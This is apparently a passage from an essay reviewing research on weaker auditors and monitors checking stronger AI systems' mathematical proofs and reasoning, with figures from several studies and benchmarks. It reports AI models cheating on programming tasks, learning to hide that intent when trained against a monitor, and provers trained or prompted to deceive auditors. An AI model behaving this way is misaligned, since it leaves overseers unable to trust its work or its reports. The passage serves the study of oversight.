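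A translator rewarded for being convincing would learn to defend the solver's mistakes. Kim and Lee therefore reverse part of the reward when the solver's answer is wrong. The translator then loses reward for a version that convinces the verifier more than its average attempt does, and the most convincing versions lose the most. Versions that convince the verifier less than average get a fixed penalty whether the solver was right or wrong. The reward thus discourages the translator from defending a mistake too well, but doesn't encourage it to make the mistake easy to see.

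Kim and Lee used small, old models, with Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while a single prover trained in the ordinary way got 22.3%. In this test, separating the solver from the translator therefore avoided almost all of the accuracy loss that comes from making solutions checkable. But some of the difference may have another cause, since they point out that the single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

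The researchers didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check, but they noticed that the translations became shorter and better organised. A translation is "faithful" here if it ends with the solver's answer, so it may give reasons that the solver never used. This is harmless if the auditor wants to know whether the answer is right, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it, but it would matter to an auditor who wants to know why the system acts as it does.

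Developers use weaker models to read a stronger model's reasoning. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-4o could catch the stronger o3-mini cheating on programming tasks this way. It also reported that training a model against such a monitor can teach the model to cheat without revealing its intention.

### What known answers leave untested

Researchers need to know which outputs are right to score an auditor, so nearly all of these experiments use questions that somebody has already answered. This excludes the cases where an auditor would be most needed. Also, if the experts missed an error, an auditor that finds it is marked wrong.

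Reliable labels are also scarcest for the hardest material. The human graders of *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could decline a proof if they found it too convoluted or lacked the expertise, and they flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. Letting graders decline proofs makes the labels more dependable, but it may remove the proofs that a weak auditor would misjudge. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which takes statements from current research, experts reviewed only 44 proofs and models judged the rest. GPT-5, the best prover in one round and also the strictest judge, accepted its own proofs of 106 out of 358 statements.

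The First Proof contest shows how much work a proper test takes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had not yet published, and four AI systems attempted them. Thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions, with at least two reports on each. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision. Thirty-nine graded proofs are far too few to measure a false acceptance rate of 1%, even if every one were wrong.

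The auditors' weakness is also artificial. Khan's judges would have caught up with the debaters if they had read the story. Haiku and Sonnet come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same text, so Haiku may know less than Sonnet but reason similarly. An experienced engineer auditing a system that outperforms every human engineer would have different weaknesses. Carro's volunteers come closest to that situation, but an expert in each field could have told them the answer.

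The experiments tested deception least. Some models were prompted to play a dishonest role, and the sneaky provers had some training for it. In most of the other studies, the prover was trying to be right. A prover with a long time to study one auditor could deceive it much more effectively than these averages suggest, as the bug in Lean's kernel showed for a much more reliable kind of auditor.

Formal proofs could provide better tests of weak auditors. An auditor could grade research proofs written in prose before anyone translated them into Lean, and the proof checker's results would then show where the auditor had been wrong. The tests could include problems that people can't solve themselves, because AI systems are now formalising results that nobody fully understands. Someone would still have to confirm that each translation matched the prose, and proofs that are easy to formalise may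 not be typical.
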